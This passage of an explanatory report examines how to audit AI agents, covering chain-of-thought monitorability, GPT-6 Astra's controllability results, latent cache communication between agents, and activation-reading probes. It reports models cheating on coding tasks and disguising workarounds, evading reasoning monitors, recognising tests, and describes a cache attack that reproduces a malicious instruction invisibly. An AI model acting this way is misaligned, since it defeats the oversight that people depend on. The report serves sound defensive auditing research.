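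Guan and colleagues found that asking an agent follow-up questions, then giving the monitor the agent's reasoning behind its replies, improved monitorability in many of their tests, though they call this result preliminary. This method could help an investigator who still has the conversation. The investigator should store the new reasoning separately, because it is the agent's later account and not a record of the original run.

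### The effects of length, model size and training

Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Companies can influence this, because many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Guan and colleagues found that a company could often get similar performance and much higher monitorability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. This requires more computing and sometimes slightly reduces capability, which they call a "monitorability tax".

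Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, could raise or lower monitorability. Mentioning relevant facts may help the model earn rewards, but long reasoning uses more tokens, and a penalty for length encourages the model to leave things out. Guan and colleagues followed two large training runs, for OpenAI o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, although it fell noticeably in the middle of the Codex Max run. Monitorability tended to rise and fall with the length of the reasoning.

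The evidence is limited to two runs on models from 2025. The comparison between developers is also limited. Guan and colleagues left out the Claude 4 and Gemini models because their developers share only summaries of the reasoning. All the monitors came from OpenAI, so OpenAI's agents may have scored better partly because they and the monitors use language in similar ways.

### Training that makes reasoning less informative

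Developers can make a model harder to monitor by rewarding or penalising its reasoning. Baker and colleagues (2025) studied models that cheated on coding tasks. According to Bürger and colleagues, the study found that monitors reading the reasoning caught the cheating very reliably. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites the same study as finding that training a model against such a monitor produces reasoning that evades it. A developer who penalises a model for writing about cheating may therefore remove the evidence of cheating without stopping it.

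Guan and colleagues tried to cause this damage to see whether their tests would detect it. They rewarded one model, about the size of o4-mini, for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell sharply, at first mainly because the model wrote much less. Later, its reasoning began to include repeated filler words such as "Weasel". They penalised another model for mentioning three specific topics, including reward hacking. Its scores fell slightly in only one of 13 evaluations, possibly because those topics seldom came up in training. A developer that ran only a few tests could miss such narrow damage.

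A developer can also apply such pressure by accident. If a program that should grade only the final answer also receives the reasoning, the model can earn rewards by making its reasoning look good. Korbak and colleagues describe several less direct routes:

- The same parts of the network help produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too.
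- People who rate answers may see the reasoning and prefer answers with pleasant reasoning. A reward system that learns from their ratings will then favour it, even if that system never reads the reasoning.
- Developers may use a monitor to find and close loopholes in training tasks. Over several training runs, this could leave mainly the kinds of cheating that the monitor can't detect.

These routes make it hard for an outsider to verify a developer's claim that it doesn't train on reasoning, because the developer may have influenced the reasoning without ever writing a rule that scores it.

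Reasoning can also drift into shorthand without any pressure to hide anything. Ordinary language uses more tokens than a model needs, so a limit on length encourages compression. For example, Anthropic reported illegible reasoning in the training of two of its 2026 models. According to the Astra system card, UK AISI found that Astra wrote in a more compressed style than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. People could generally understand it, but it contained more phrases with unclear meanings. UK AISI expected some of these to make sense with the right context, such as OpenAI's internal categories for cybersecurity requests, but not others. It also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became less legible in the later turns of long tasks.

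Guan and colleagues argue that their tests already account for shorthand, because a monitor's score should fall if strange wording hides something important. This argument works for automated monitoring but is less useful for judging an audit trail, since a monitor from the same company as the agent may understand shorthand that a human investigator doesn't. Anyone who plans to rely on the reasoning in a dispute should also have people read a sample of it, preferably from the end of long runs.

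### Whether models can control their reasoning

A model that can control what it writes in its reasoning could leave out evidence that a monitor needs. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* measures this ability, called controllability, with a test set of more than 13,000 tasks. The tasks include ordinary instructions about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The 13 models tested followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

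Larger models had somewhat more control. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer or had more training. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, the score of one small open-weight model fell more than tenfold. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. It also warned that the test is a stand-in, because a model may be better or worse at concealing a harmful plan than at using lowercase letters on request. OpenAI therefore presented the test as an early warning and began reporting the results for new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

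GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, followed the instructions much more often than earlier models. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed them 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. GPT-6 Sol, released later the same month, followed them 23.2% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 15.4% maximum in the earlier study, because they cover only reasoning in that length range.

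In one example from the system card, the models were told to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing the instruction and then broke it, while Astra followed it from the first word and solved the problem. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, although the earlier study had suggested that further training reduces control. OpenAI has not found the cause. It is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and says the change goes along with Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing anything.

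### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives the details, which are based on the tests Guan and colleagues designed, a few other tests, and separate measurements by UK AISI.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Monitorability from reasoning alone | Higher at most lengths | Lower at most lengths |
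| Monitorability from actions alone | Lower | Higher |
| Monitorability from everything | Higher at most lengths | Lower at most lengths |
| Controllability, OpenAI's test (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability, UK AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Mathematics without written reasoning, UK AISI's test | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

Most of the fall in monitorability comes from shorter reasoning. Astra writes less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol at the same setting, and more often writes little or none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the gap in monitorability largely closed in several tests, at least for longer reasoning. A company that needs an audit trail therefore has good reason to choose a higher reasoning setting, though that may not solve the problem.

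In two tests, Astra's reasoning remained less monitorable even when it was long. In one of them, a medical test where the patient suggests a diagnosis, the suggestion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical argument. Its final answers, however, cited the patient's suggestion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. In Young's hint tests on open-weight models, by contrast, signs of the hint appeared far more often in the reasoning than in the answers. An auditor should therefore keep both the reasoning and the final answers.

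Wording caused a smaller problem. When Astra cheated on impossible coding tasks, it often described the workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described getting round a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but euphemism makes cheating harder for a monitor to detect whether or not it is deliberate.

Astra's higher scores from actions alone are only partly good news. Its final answers were more candid in some tests, but in one test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra scored higher because it hid them less skilfully. OpenAI says Astra's intention to hide them was no weaker.

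UK AISI tested models on competition mathematics problems with no written reasoning. It reports each model's time horizon, which is how long people take on problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's was more than eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's, although UK AISI cautions that it may be too high if similar problems appeared in the training data. If the increase is real, the working-memory argument covers fewer tasks, because many that once required written reasoning no longer do. Customers can't turn Astra's reasoning off, but Astra can still write very little of it.

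The architecture may also matter. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' concern about reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs information through some layers more than once. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, but that leaves open whether looping helped Astra do more without writing out its reasoning.

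Some models, including Astra, can evade monitors that read their reasoning when testers instruct them to. OpenAI argues that such evasion may be largely limited to tasks that don't need written reasoning, because it found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. The forum post *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* says the evidence doesn't justify that claim. The doubt is reasonable, because failing to find an ability in a limited set of tests is weaker evidence than finding one.

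OpenAI released Astra partly because Astra violated safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in other tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also saw little misbehaviour. But at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning indicated awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rate of misbehaviour as strong evidence that the model was safe. Apollo could make this comparison only because it had access to the reasoning. If a model wrote less, its reasoning might not show that it had detected the test.

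Opinions differ on how long this kind of monitoring will remain useful. The post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year such monitoring very probably won't be able to do its current job. OpenAI says that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour, and that it is looking at alternatives, including monitors that read activations. The decline may vary between models, since GPT-6 Sol's controllability rose much less than Astra's.

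OpenAI has access to Astra's full reasoning when it monitors customers' tool-using sessions, but customers get at most a summary. In UK AISI's tests on long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. If the same happens in ordinary use, a company that runs its own monitor on Astra will have to rely mainly on the model's actions.

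## Auditing systems that reason or communicate in vectors

Hint tests and monitors require text. Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, but OpenAI can read what it does write. Other designs use vectors, which are lists of numbers, to let a model reason for many steps or pass its work to another model without producing any text. In version (c) of the supplier payment case, for example, one agent passed its KV cache to another.

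### How a model reasons without writing

In an ordinary model, the top layer computes a vector, called the hidden state, for the latest position in the text. The software uses this vector to pick the next token, and only that token enters the bottom layer for the next pass. This discards a lot of information. If the model gives "register" a probability of 60% and "email" 40%, and the software picks "register", the next input is "register" without either probability.

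Coconut, a latent reasoning method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds the model's hidden state straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. The model can repeat this many times before it goes back to writing tokens, and none of those steps appear in the transcript.

Recurrent-depth models, such as the looped transformer that Astra is reported to be, take a more limited approach. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a model with four layers that runs the middle two three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The input goes through eight layers of processing, as in an ordinary eight-layer model, and then the model writes a token as usual.

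For an auditor, the important quantity is how much processing a model can do between one token and the next. Suppose working out a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model with 100 layers needs at least ten passes, so it has to write at least nine tokens before it finishes the plan. If the model ran all its layers ten times per pass, it could finish the plan before writing anything. An ordinary model with 1,000 layers could do the same, so looping through layers is only one way to create this problem.

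Astral Codex Ten gives two reasons why developers don't simply loop without limit. Each loop takes computing time, so a model with a fixed computing budget can write fewer tokens. Models also learn to reason in text partly by imitating people who reason in text, and they have no similar examples of long reasoning in vectors. Repeating a layer is also less useful than adding a new one, because a new layer gives the model more room for knowledge.

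### How one model passes vectors to another

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) describes several systems in which models exchange vectors instead of messages. In one of them, LatentMAS, every agent is a copy of the same model. The first agent processes its material and reasons in vectors, without choosing any tokens. The software then copies the keys and values from each of the first agent's layers and places them before the second agent's own keys and values in the same layer. In a chain of four such agents, only the last has to write any text.

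Other systems change what the sender passes on. Cache-to-Cache trains a small network to convert one model's cache into a form another model can use. KVComm sends the cache from only some layers. Interlat sends hidden states instead of a cache.

Developers have models exchange vectors partly for speed, because the sender doesn't have to write its work out one token at a time and the receiver doesn't have to process it again. They also hope to preserve information that the sender would lose by putting its work into words. However, this requires either identical models or a trained converter, and people can't read the messages.

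### What a vector can hold and what it costs to log

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information (log₂ 128,000 = 16.97). A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much.

These figures are upper limits. A predictable word carries much less than 17 bits, and a receiver may use only a small part of what a vector could hold. For example, *KVMARK* reports that agents' accuracy on maths problems was 93.0% whether their cache was stored with 16 bits per number or 8.

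A cache is larger than a single hidden state because it contains keys and values from every layer. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, has 36 layers. Each layer stores keys and values for 8 attention heads (parts of a layer that look back at earlier text), with 128 numbers per head. For each token, the cache therefore contains

36 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (keys and values) = 73,728 numbers

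At 2 bytes per number, that is 147,456 bytes, or about 147 kilobytes for a token whose text takes up around 4 bytes.

Suppose the finance assistant hands over 1,000 caches a day, each covering 5,000 tokens of emails and register entries. The last row below uses an assumed storage price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month.

| What the company stores | As text | As a cache |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 4 bytes | 147 kilobytes |
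| One handoff of 5,000 tokens | 20 kilobytes | 737 megabytes |
| One year of handoffs | 7.3 gigabytes | 269 terabytes |
| Monthly bill for that year's records | $0.15 | About $5,400 |

A bank could afford to save the whole cache at each handoff, but a small company might not. In a chain of agents, each agent adds to the cache without changing the earlier part, so the company can save only the new part each time. If three agents each add 5,000 tokens, this halves the total from 30,000 tokens to 15,000. *KVMARK* also describes work by Li and colleagues that shortens the cache before sending it, keeping only 10 to 20% of the token positions. A company using that method would need to log only the shortened version.

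The cheapest option may be to save the input that produced the cache instead of the cache itself. In LatentMAS, the sender makes no random choices, so the same model with the same input should produce the same cache. The company could keep the input text, the exact model version, the settings and a hash of the original cache. It should test whether it can reproduce the cache before relying on this method, because small rounding differences between machines would change the hash. The method also fails if a provider retires the model.

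Stored caches can also be a privacy risk, even though an employee can't search them for a customer's name. *KVMARK* describes research on limiting how much of an agent's sensitive input an attacker could reconstruct from its cache. The company should therefore protect and delete caches under the same rules as the text they were computed from.

### Swapping caches to find out what they carry

LatentMAS's developers reported an average gain of 2.8% across nine benchmarks over a version that communicates in text. On the model and benchmark combinations that Cheng and colleagues later examined, the difference ranged from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 2.3. The developers credited the improvement to the "latent thoughts" in the cache.

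A higher score doesn't prove that explanation. Putting any normal-looking cache in front of the receiver might change how it answers, whatever the cache contains. In August 2026, Cheng and colleagues published an audit that separates the two effects. They gave the receiver the same question with different caches:

- the right one
- one from a different question
- a blank one, with every number set to zero
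- random numbers with the same average and spread as the real cache

The second cache is the most informative comparison. It is as well formed as the right one and comes from the same set, so if the receiver does worse with it, the cause must be its content. An auditor who used only a blank cache could not separate the effect of the content from the effect of having a working cache.

Their first experiment used information that only the sender had. The sender read four invented facts, such as that "invyqqz" keeps the signal word "zevrlel", and the receiver had to say which of four names went with a given word. The other experiments used standard benchmarks, where the receiver could see the whole question. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

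| Test | Right cache | Another question's cache | Blank cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only the sender had | 100% | 11% | 2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 75.2% | 74.8% | 60.5% |

In the first test, the cache clearly carried facts from one model to the other. When the sender read a list that didn't contain the answer, the receiver got 24% right, about the same as guessing. It did even worse when given another question's cache, because about 64% of its answers matched the facts in that cache.

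On the benchmarks, the right cache was no better than the wrong one. On MedQA, blanking the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but only 0.4 of those points depended on having the right cache. Without the swap, the blanking result would have looked like strong evidence that the sender's thoughts were useful. Replacing the cache with random numbers reduced accuracy almost to zero on all the benchmarks, so the receiver was not simply ignoring the cache.

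Cheng and colleagues repeated the benchmark tests on three sizes of Qwen3, with 500 questions and five runs for each combination of model and test. In all seven combinations, they could rule out the claimed benefit of 2.8 points or more from the right cache. They found one small benefit, of 1.5 points, for the smallest model on school maths. On a second family of models, they detected no benefit but couldn't rule out one of 2.8 points.

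The audit found support for the claim that caches can transfer private facts, but little support for the explanation of the benchmark gains. It compared caches only with other caches, so it doesn't show that text would have worked better. LatentMAS may still beat the text version for some reason unrelated to the content of each cache. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, the similar study described at the start, also concluded that overall accuracy doesn't show what a latent message contributes.

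The first test also produced very different results for two other systems. As a check, the researchers put the sender's facts into the receiver's prompt as text.

| System | Right cache | Another question's cache | Facts given as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | Nearly 100% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 23% | Nearly 100% |

KVComm, which sent 11 of 36 layers, passed on some of the facts, while Cache-to-Cache passed on none that the test could detect. Cheng and colleagues tried only one configuration of each, and random strings of letters may be unusually hard to convert between models. The test therefore doesn't show that Cache-to-Cache's reported gains are false. But a buyer can't assume that a latent channel transmits exact details just because the system scores well.

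Even LatentMAS was less reliable on one model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, where the receiver got 85% right from the cache and almost 100% from the text. This comparison favours text, because the facts went into the prompt word for word and no sender had to summarise them. But a payments system could also put an account number into the prompt word for word, so it has little to gain by sending the number in a cache.

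An investigator could use the same swap on version (c), rerunning the second agent with a dummy bank and the cache from another invoice. If the agent then paid that invoice's supplier, the account number must have come through the cache. To find out whether the cache also contained the warning that the register had a different number, the investigator would need to have prepared a pair of caches that differed only in that fact.

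### What an auditor can no longer do

The auditor can search a text message for "9075" and find every place where the false account number appears. A cache has no fixed place or format for an account number, and the keys and values for the same digits depend on the text before them. Searching the cache for a matching pattern of numbers therefore won't reliably find the account number.

Auditors also can't quote a cache the way they can quote a written message. If the finance assistant wrote "the supplier has changed banks", the auditor can put that sentence in a report, and the supplier, the bank and a court can all read it. With a cache, the auditor can offer only an expert's interpretation, which an expert hired by the other side can dispute.

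Ordinary human review is no longer possible either. A manager who reads 20 messages a week might notice that the agent has started to accept bank details from emails, but would learn nothing from 20 caches. Any review has to use software, and somebody has to test whether that software works on the model being audited.

Finally, tampering becomes harder to notice. Anyone can spot a changed account number in a written message by comparing it with the invoice. *KVMARK* describes an attack by Wang and colleagues on caches in transit. They ran tasks with and without a malicious text instruction, averaged the differences between the resulting caches, and added that average to new caches. This reproduced the instruction's effect without the instruction appearing anywhere. One such change kept 92% of its harmful effect on examples the attackers hadn't used to create it.

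### What a watermark can prove

*KVMARK* tries to protect caches with a watermark, a hidden pattern that only someone with a secret key can check. At each layer, the software uses the key to choose 16 of the 128 numbers per head and adds or subtracts a small amount from each. The checker uses the same key to work out which numbers should have had an amount subtracted, flips the sign of those numbers, and takes an average. If the watermark is there, the small amounts add up, while the cache's original values largely cancel out. The watermark had no clear effect on the agents' accuracy.

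The check is good at establishing where a cache came from. In 1,500 handoffs, caches scored at least 0.291 with the right key and at most 0.007 with a wrong one, and the checker accepts anything above 0.01. When the key also depended on the user's question, only 1 of 500 caches passed when reused for a different question. The checker can also look for the first agent's watermark at the end of a chain. It found the watermark in all 500 normal runs, but only 3 times when the second agent had discarded its input and made something up. A company could use this to catch an agent that ignores its input.

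It is much weaker at detecting changes. The following results come from attacks on a four-agent system solving school maths problems.

| Change to the cache | Watermark score | Agents' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Moderate noise in the values | 0.291 | 0.0% |
| Strong noise in the keys and values | 0.036 | 1.0% |
| Wang and colleagues' attack, at medium strength | 0.302 | 1.4% |

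The paper reports 100% detection for attacks like these, but it counted a detection whenever the watermark survived. Under its rule, a cache passes if it scores above 0.01, so all the altered caches in the table would have passed, including one that reduced the agents' accuracy to zero.

*KVMARK* had more success comparing scores layer by layer. After an attack on 17 of the model's 36 layers, the scores fell in all 17 and in none of the others. But the baseline was the scores of the same caches before the attack, averaged over 500 examples. A company that receives one altered cache has no clean copy to compare it with. The developers suggest using typical scores for each layer instead, but the drops were small (from 0.136 to 0.122 at one layer, for example), so this might not work for a single cache.

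An ordinary cryptographic check is better for this purpose. *KVMARK* describes work by Brito and Baquero, who had the sender attach a code computed from the cache and a secret key. Their checker accepted all 774 genuine caches and rejected all 295 that someone had replaced on the way. A company could do this for every handoff and put a hash of each cache in its tamper-evident log. The watermark is a useful addition where agents might ignore their input, which a valid code from the last sender wouldn't reveal.

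The watermark may also be slow. Its developers measured about 224 milliseconds to add it to a cache of 14 tokens and 154 to check it, and they say both times grow in proportion to the cache's length. At that rate, a cache of 5,000 tokens would take 80 seconds to mark and 55 to check. They expect faster code to reduce these times considerably. The pattern also depends on each token's position, so systems that drop tokens to save memory will cause false alarms.

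These checks don't make a cache readable. If an email tells the finance assistant to ignore the register and the assistant obeys, its cache will pass every check, because nobody has altered it. *KVMARK* acknowledges that its method can't detect an agent that reads its input, adds a valid watermark and passes on misleading content.

### Text copies and whether the receiver uses them

Some designs add text that is meant to restore a readable record. The auditor needs to know whether the receiver used that text or the system produced it only for people to read.

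The system that Brito and Baquero studied sends a short text and a cache of hidden state separately. An attacker could change the cache and leave the text alone, so anyone reading the text would see nothing wrong. The system's answers depended heavily on the cache, since removing one agent's hidden state made nearly half of the previously correct answers fail.

A receiver can also rely on the text. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the receiver had the correct list of facts in its prompt but the cache from another question. It answered every question correctly, although the same kind of wrong cache had badly misled it when it had no text. The task was simple, and the prompt contained the whole answer. With a vague message, such as "invoice checked, ready to pay", the receiver would depend on the cache for everything else. To test a particular system, the auditor can pair the text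 from one case with the cache from another and see which one the receiver follows.

**Decoding the vectors into text.** Another approach trains a model to describe vectors in words. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a method from Anthropic in which a second model tries to rebuild the original vector from the description, to check how much information the description preserved. The receiver still uses the vector, not the description.

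A stricter test would give the receiver the rebuilt vector in place of the original. If the receiver acted the same way, the description would have preserved the information that mattered for that action. The auditor should also reword the description before rebuilding the vector, to rule out a code hidden in the wording. Lanham and colleagues reworded written reasoning for the same purpose.

With **periodic text checkpoints**, a system could reason in vectors for a limited number of steps and then have to write down its conclusions. Looped transformers already do something similar by writing a token after each set of loops. Anyone with the model and its complete input and output text can recompute the cache, so the text still determines everything available to the next pass.

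If a Coconut-style model writes a summary after 50 latent steps but keeps the vectors from those steps in its cache, its next pass can use the vectors and ignore the summary. The summary works as a checkpoint only if the software deletes the vectors and restarts the model from the text alone. Similarly, when one agent passes work to another, the second agent would have to receive only the text. The record would then contain everything that crossed the checkpoint, though not necessarily the reasons behind it.

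| Remedy | Does the receiver use the text? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Text beside the cache | Possibly | Pair one case's text with another's cache |
| Text decoded from vectors | No, it uses the vectors | Rebuild the vectors from reworded text and rerun the receiver |
| Text checkpoints | Yes, if nothing else gets through | Confirm that the software deletes the vectors |

Checkpoints give the auditor the best evidence, but each time a system stops to write text, it loses some of the speed and detail that make vectors useful. A designer could limit this loss by requiring text only before important actions, such as payments.

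### Research prototypes and products

The systems that pass caches between models are research prototypes. Cheng and colleagues tested released code on open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Coconut is also a research method, and according to Astral Codex Ten, developers can't yet train a model to reason in vectors for as long as a problem requires.

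At least one AI product probably uses recurrent depth. On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra does, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this. He instead said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

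After the report, an article by the AI researcher Raschka called the claims about Astra's architecture rumours, while Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* stated as fact that OpenAI had made a change letting its models think for longer before each token. Fortune reported that Pachocki had promised to share more details. An auditor has enough evidence to assume that Astra loops some of its layers, but not to work out how many times.

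Even if the report is right, Astra doesn't reason the way Coconut does. It still writes tokens between passes, and if Pachocki's figure is accurate, it does at most about twice as much processing before each token as a model from 2023. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Part of the concern is about precedent, since some researchers think no company should weaken monitoring at all to gain performance. Pachocki's figure doesn't address that objection, but it suggests that the immediate harm to monitoring from looping is limited.

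Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said Astra was harder to monitor because it was more intelligent, not because of its architecture, according to Gizmodo. In November, however, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written text when they are better at predicting text, and also after some changes to their architecture. Looping could therefore have contributed to the decline, although monitoring would probably have become harder even without it.

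The trend may be continuing. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does. That result alone doesn't show whether the newer model loops more, because the model could also have become better at controlling what it writes.

Customers can't tell from the API whether a model loops its layers, since the API returns tokens either way. They can ask the provider how much processing the model does between tokens, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured for Gemma 3. They should also ask whether any state that was never text passes between requests or between agents. For OpenAI's models, that question applies to the encrypted items that replace long conversations. It is still unclear what form those items take.

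## Reading a model's internal states and re-running its decisions

When the text is missing or doubtful, an auditor can examine the model's internal computations. In the supplier payment case, the agent's written reasoning might never mention the register, or one agent might have passed its work to the next as a cache instead of text. The auditor could then look for signs that the model had detected the difference between the two account numbers before it paid.

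Reading a model's internal states requires its weights, the numbers that training produced. A company has the weights if it runs an open-weight model, but for a hosted model it needs the provider's help. The company doesn't need to log the internal states, called activations, as the agent works, because anyone with the weights and the complete input can recompute them later. Most methods read one vector per token. Each layer receives this vector from the layer below and adds to it.

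### Training a probe to detect one thing

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to answer one question, such as whether the model registers a mismatch between two account numbers. An auditor could build one as follows:

1. Write many invoice cases, half with matching account numbers and half without.
2. Run them through the model and save the vector at one layer and one position, such as the last digit of the second account number.
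3. Fit a set of weights w and a constant b so that p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is close to 1 for mismatches and close to 0 for matches. Here h is the saved vector and w·h is a weighted sum of its numbers.
4. Test the probe on new cases with different wording.

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses a probe to test whether a model represents the unstated link in a two-step question. For example, if the question is where the author of a certain novel was born, the link is the author. The probe reads the model's internal vector at two positions, and a detection at either one counts. This catches more cases than reading one position but also raises more false alarms. If each reading had a 5% false-alarm rate and the false alarms were independent, the combined rate would be nearly 10%.

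A probe can easily learn the wrong thing. If all the mismatched invoices in the training set also sound urgent, it may detect urgency instead of mismatches. Even an accurate probe may find information the model holds but doesn't use, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

### Projecting activations onto words

Vocabulary projection lets an auditor inspect a model's internal states without choosing a question in advance. A model normally multiplies its top-layer vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The "logit lens" applies the same matrix to a vector from a lower layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It needs no training data, but it becomes less reliable at lower layers, which arrange information differently from the top layer.

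The "tuned lens" corrects for this with a translator for each layer, trained on ordinary text to match the model's final output as closely as possible. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer instead of showing the intermediate steps an auditor wants.

Their own method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to a vector at one layer would affect the top-layer vectors at the current and later tokens. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. The lens then scores each token by

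softmax(U · norm(J · h))

where h is the vector, U is the model's usual output matrix, norm rescales the result and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Leaving out J gives the logit lens. Because of the averaging, the list contains words that the vector makes the model more likely to say in general, even if it doesn't say them in this case.

The Jacobian lens can show only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and an account number would probably appear in pieces. The lists it produces also don't show how the concepts relate. If a list contained "email", "register" and "wrong", the auditor couldn't tell whether "wrong" referred to the email or the register. The lists from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unintelligible.

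### Describing activations in sentences

A third approach trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) created these "oracles" by further training copies of the model under study. The training data include activations paired with questions whose answers the researchers already know from the text the activations came from. To use an oracle, the auditor inserts activations into its prompt where words would normally go, then asks a question. The researchers report that their oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests.

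The natural language autoencoder, the Anthropic method that rebuilds a vector from its description, doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The describing and rebuilding models both start as copies of the model under study and first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of ordinary texts. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that allow a closer match:

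score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors / average squared error of always guessing the mean vector)

The score, which would be 1 for a perfect copy, was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The method also generates about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so reading every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

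Both methods sometimes produce false claims. One description falsely stated that a text on Korean history mentioned a particular chronicle. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it gave a made-up explanation involving memorable brand names. Oracles can also be vague. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between information being present in the activations and the oracle being able to put it into words, so an oracle that reports no mismatch may have missed one.

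### Words a model could say but doesn't

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to study what Claude models represent internally but don't output. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the part of the activations representing "spider" with the equivalent part for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

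They also tested whether the part of a vector that the lens can read matters more than the rest. They built vectors for many concepts without using the lens, then split each into a part that the lens's words could express and a remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. They then told the model to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to change what it named. Swapping the readable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with only 5% for the remainder.

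The lens therefore picks out content that the model can report and reason with, including content it leaves out of its answer. But models do a lot of routine work without using this content. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

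An auditor could use the lens to look for an unwritten plan, but an agent might routinely copy an account number from an email without the lens showing any sign that the agent had considered the register. The method also works less well on numbers. Swaps of number words often failed, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the lens reads them badly.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The explainer *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but this falls far short of an independent test of the main results.

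### Decoding latent reasoning

Researchers have also used vocabulary projection on models that reason in vectors. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied Coconut and a similar method, CODI, which learns from a version of the model that reasons in text. They used two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, each with six latent steps.

The researchers first checked whether the models needed their latent reasoning steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer after the researchers removed all of these steps, so decoding them would have revealed little about how the models reached those answers. The models did need the steps for school arithmetic.

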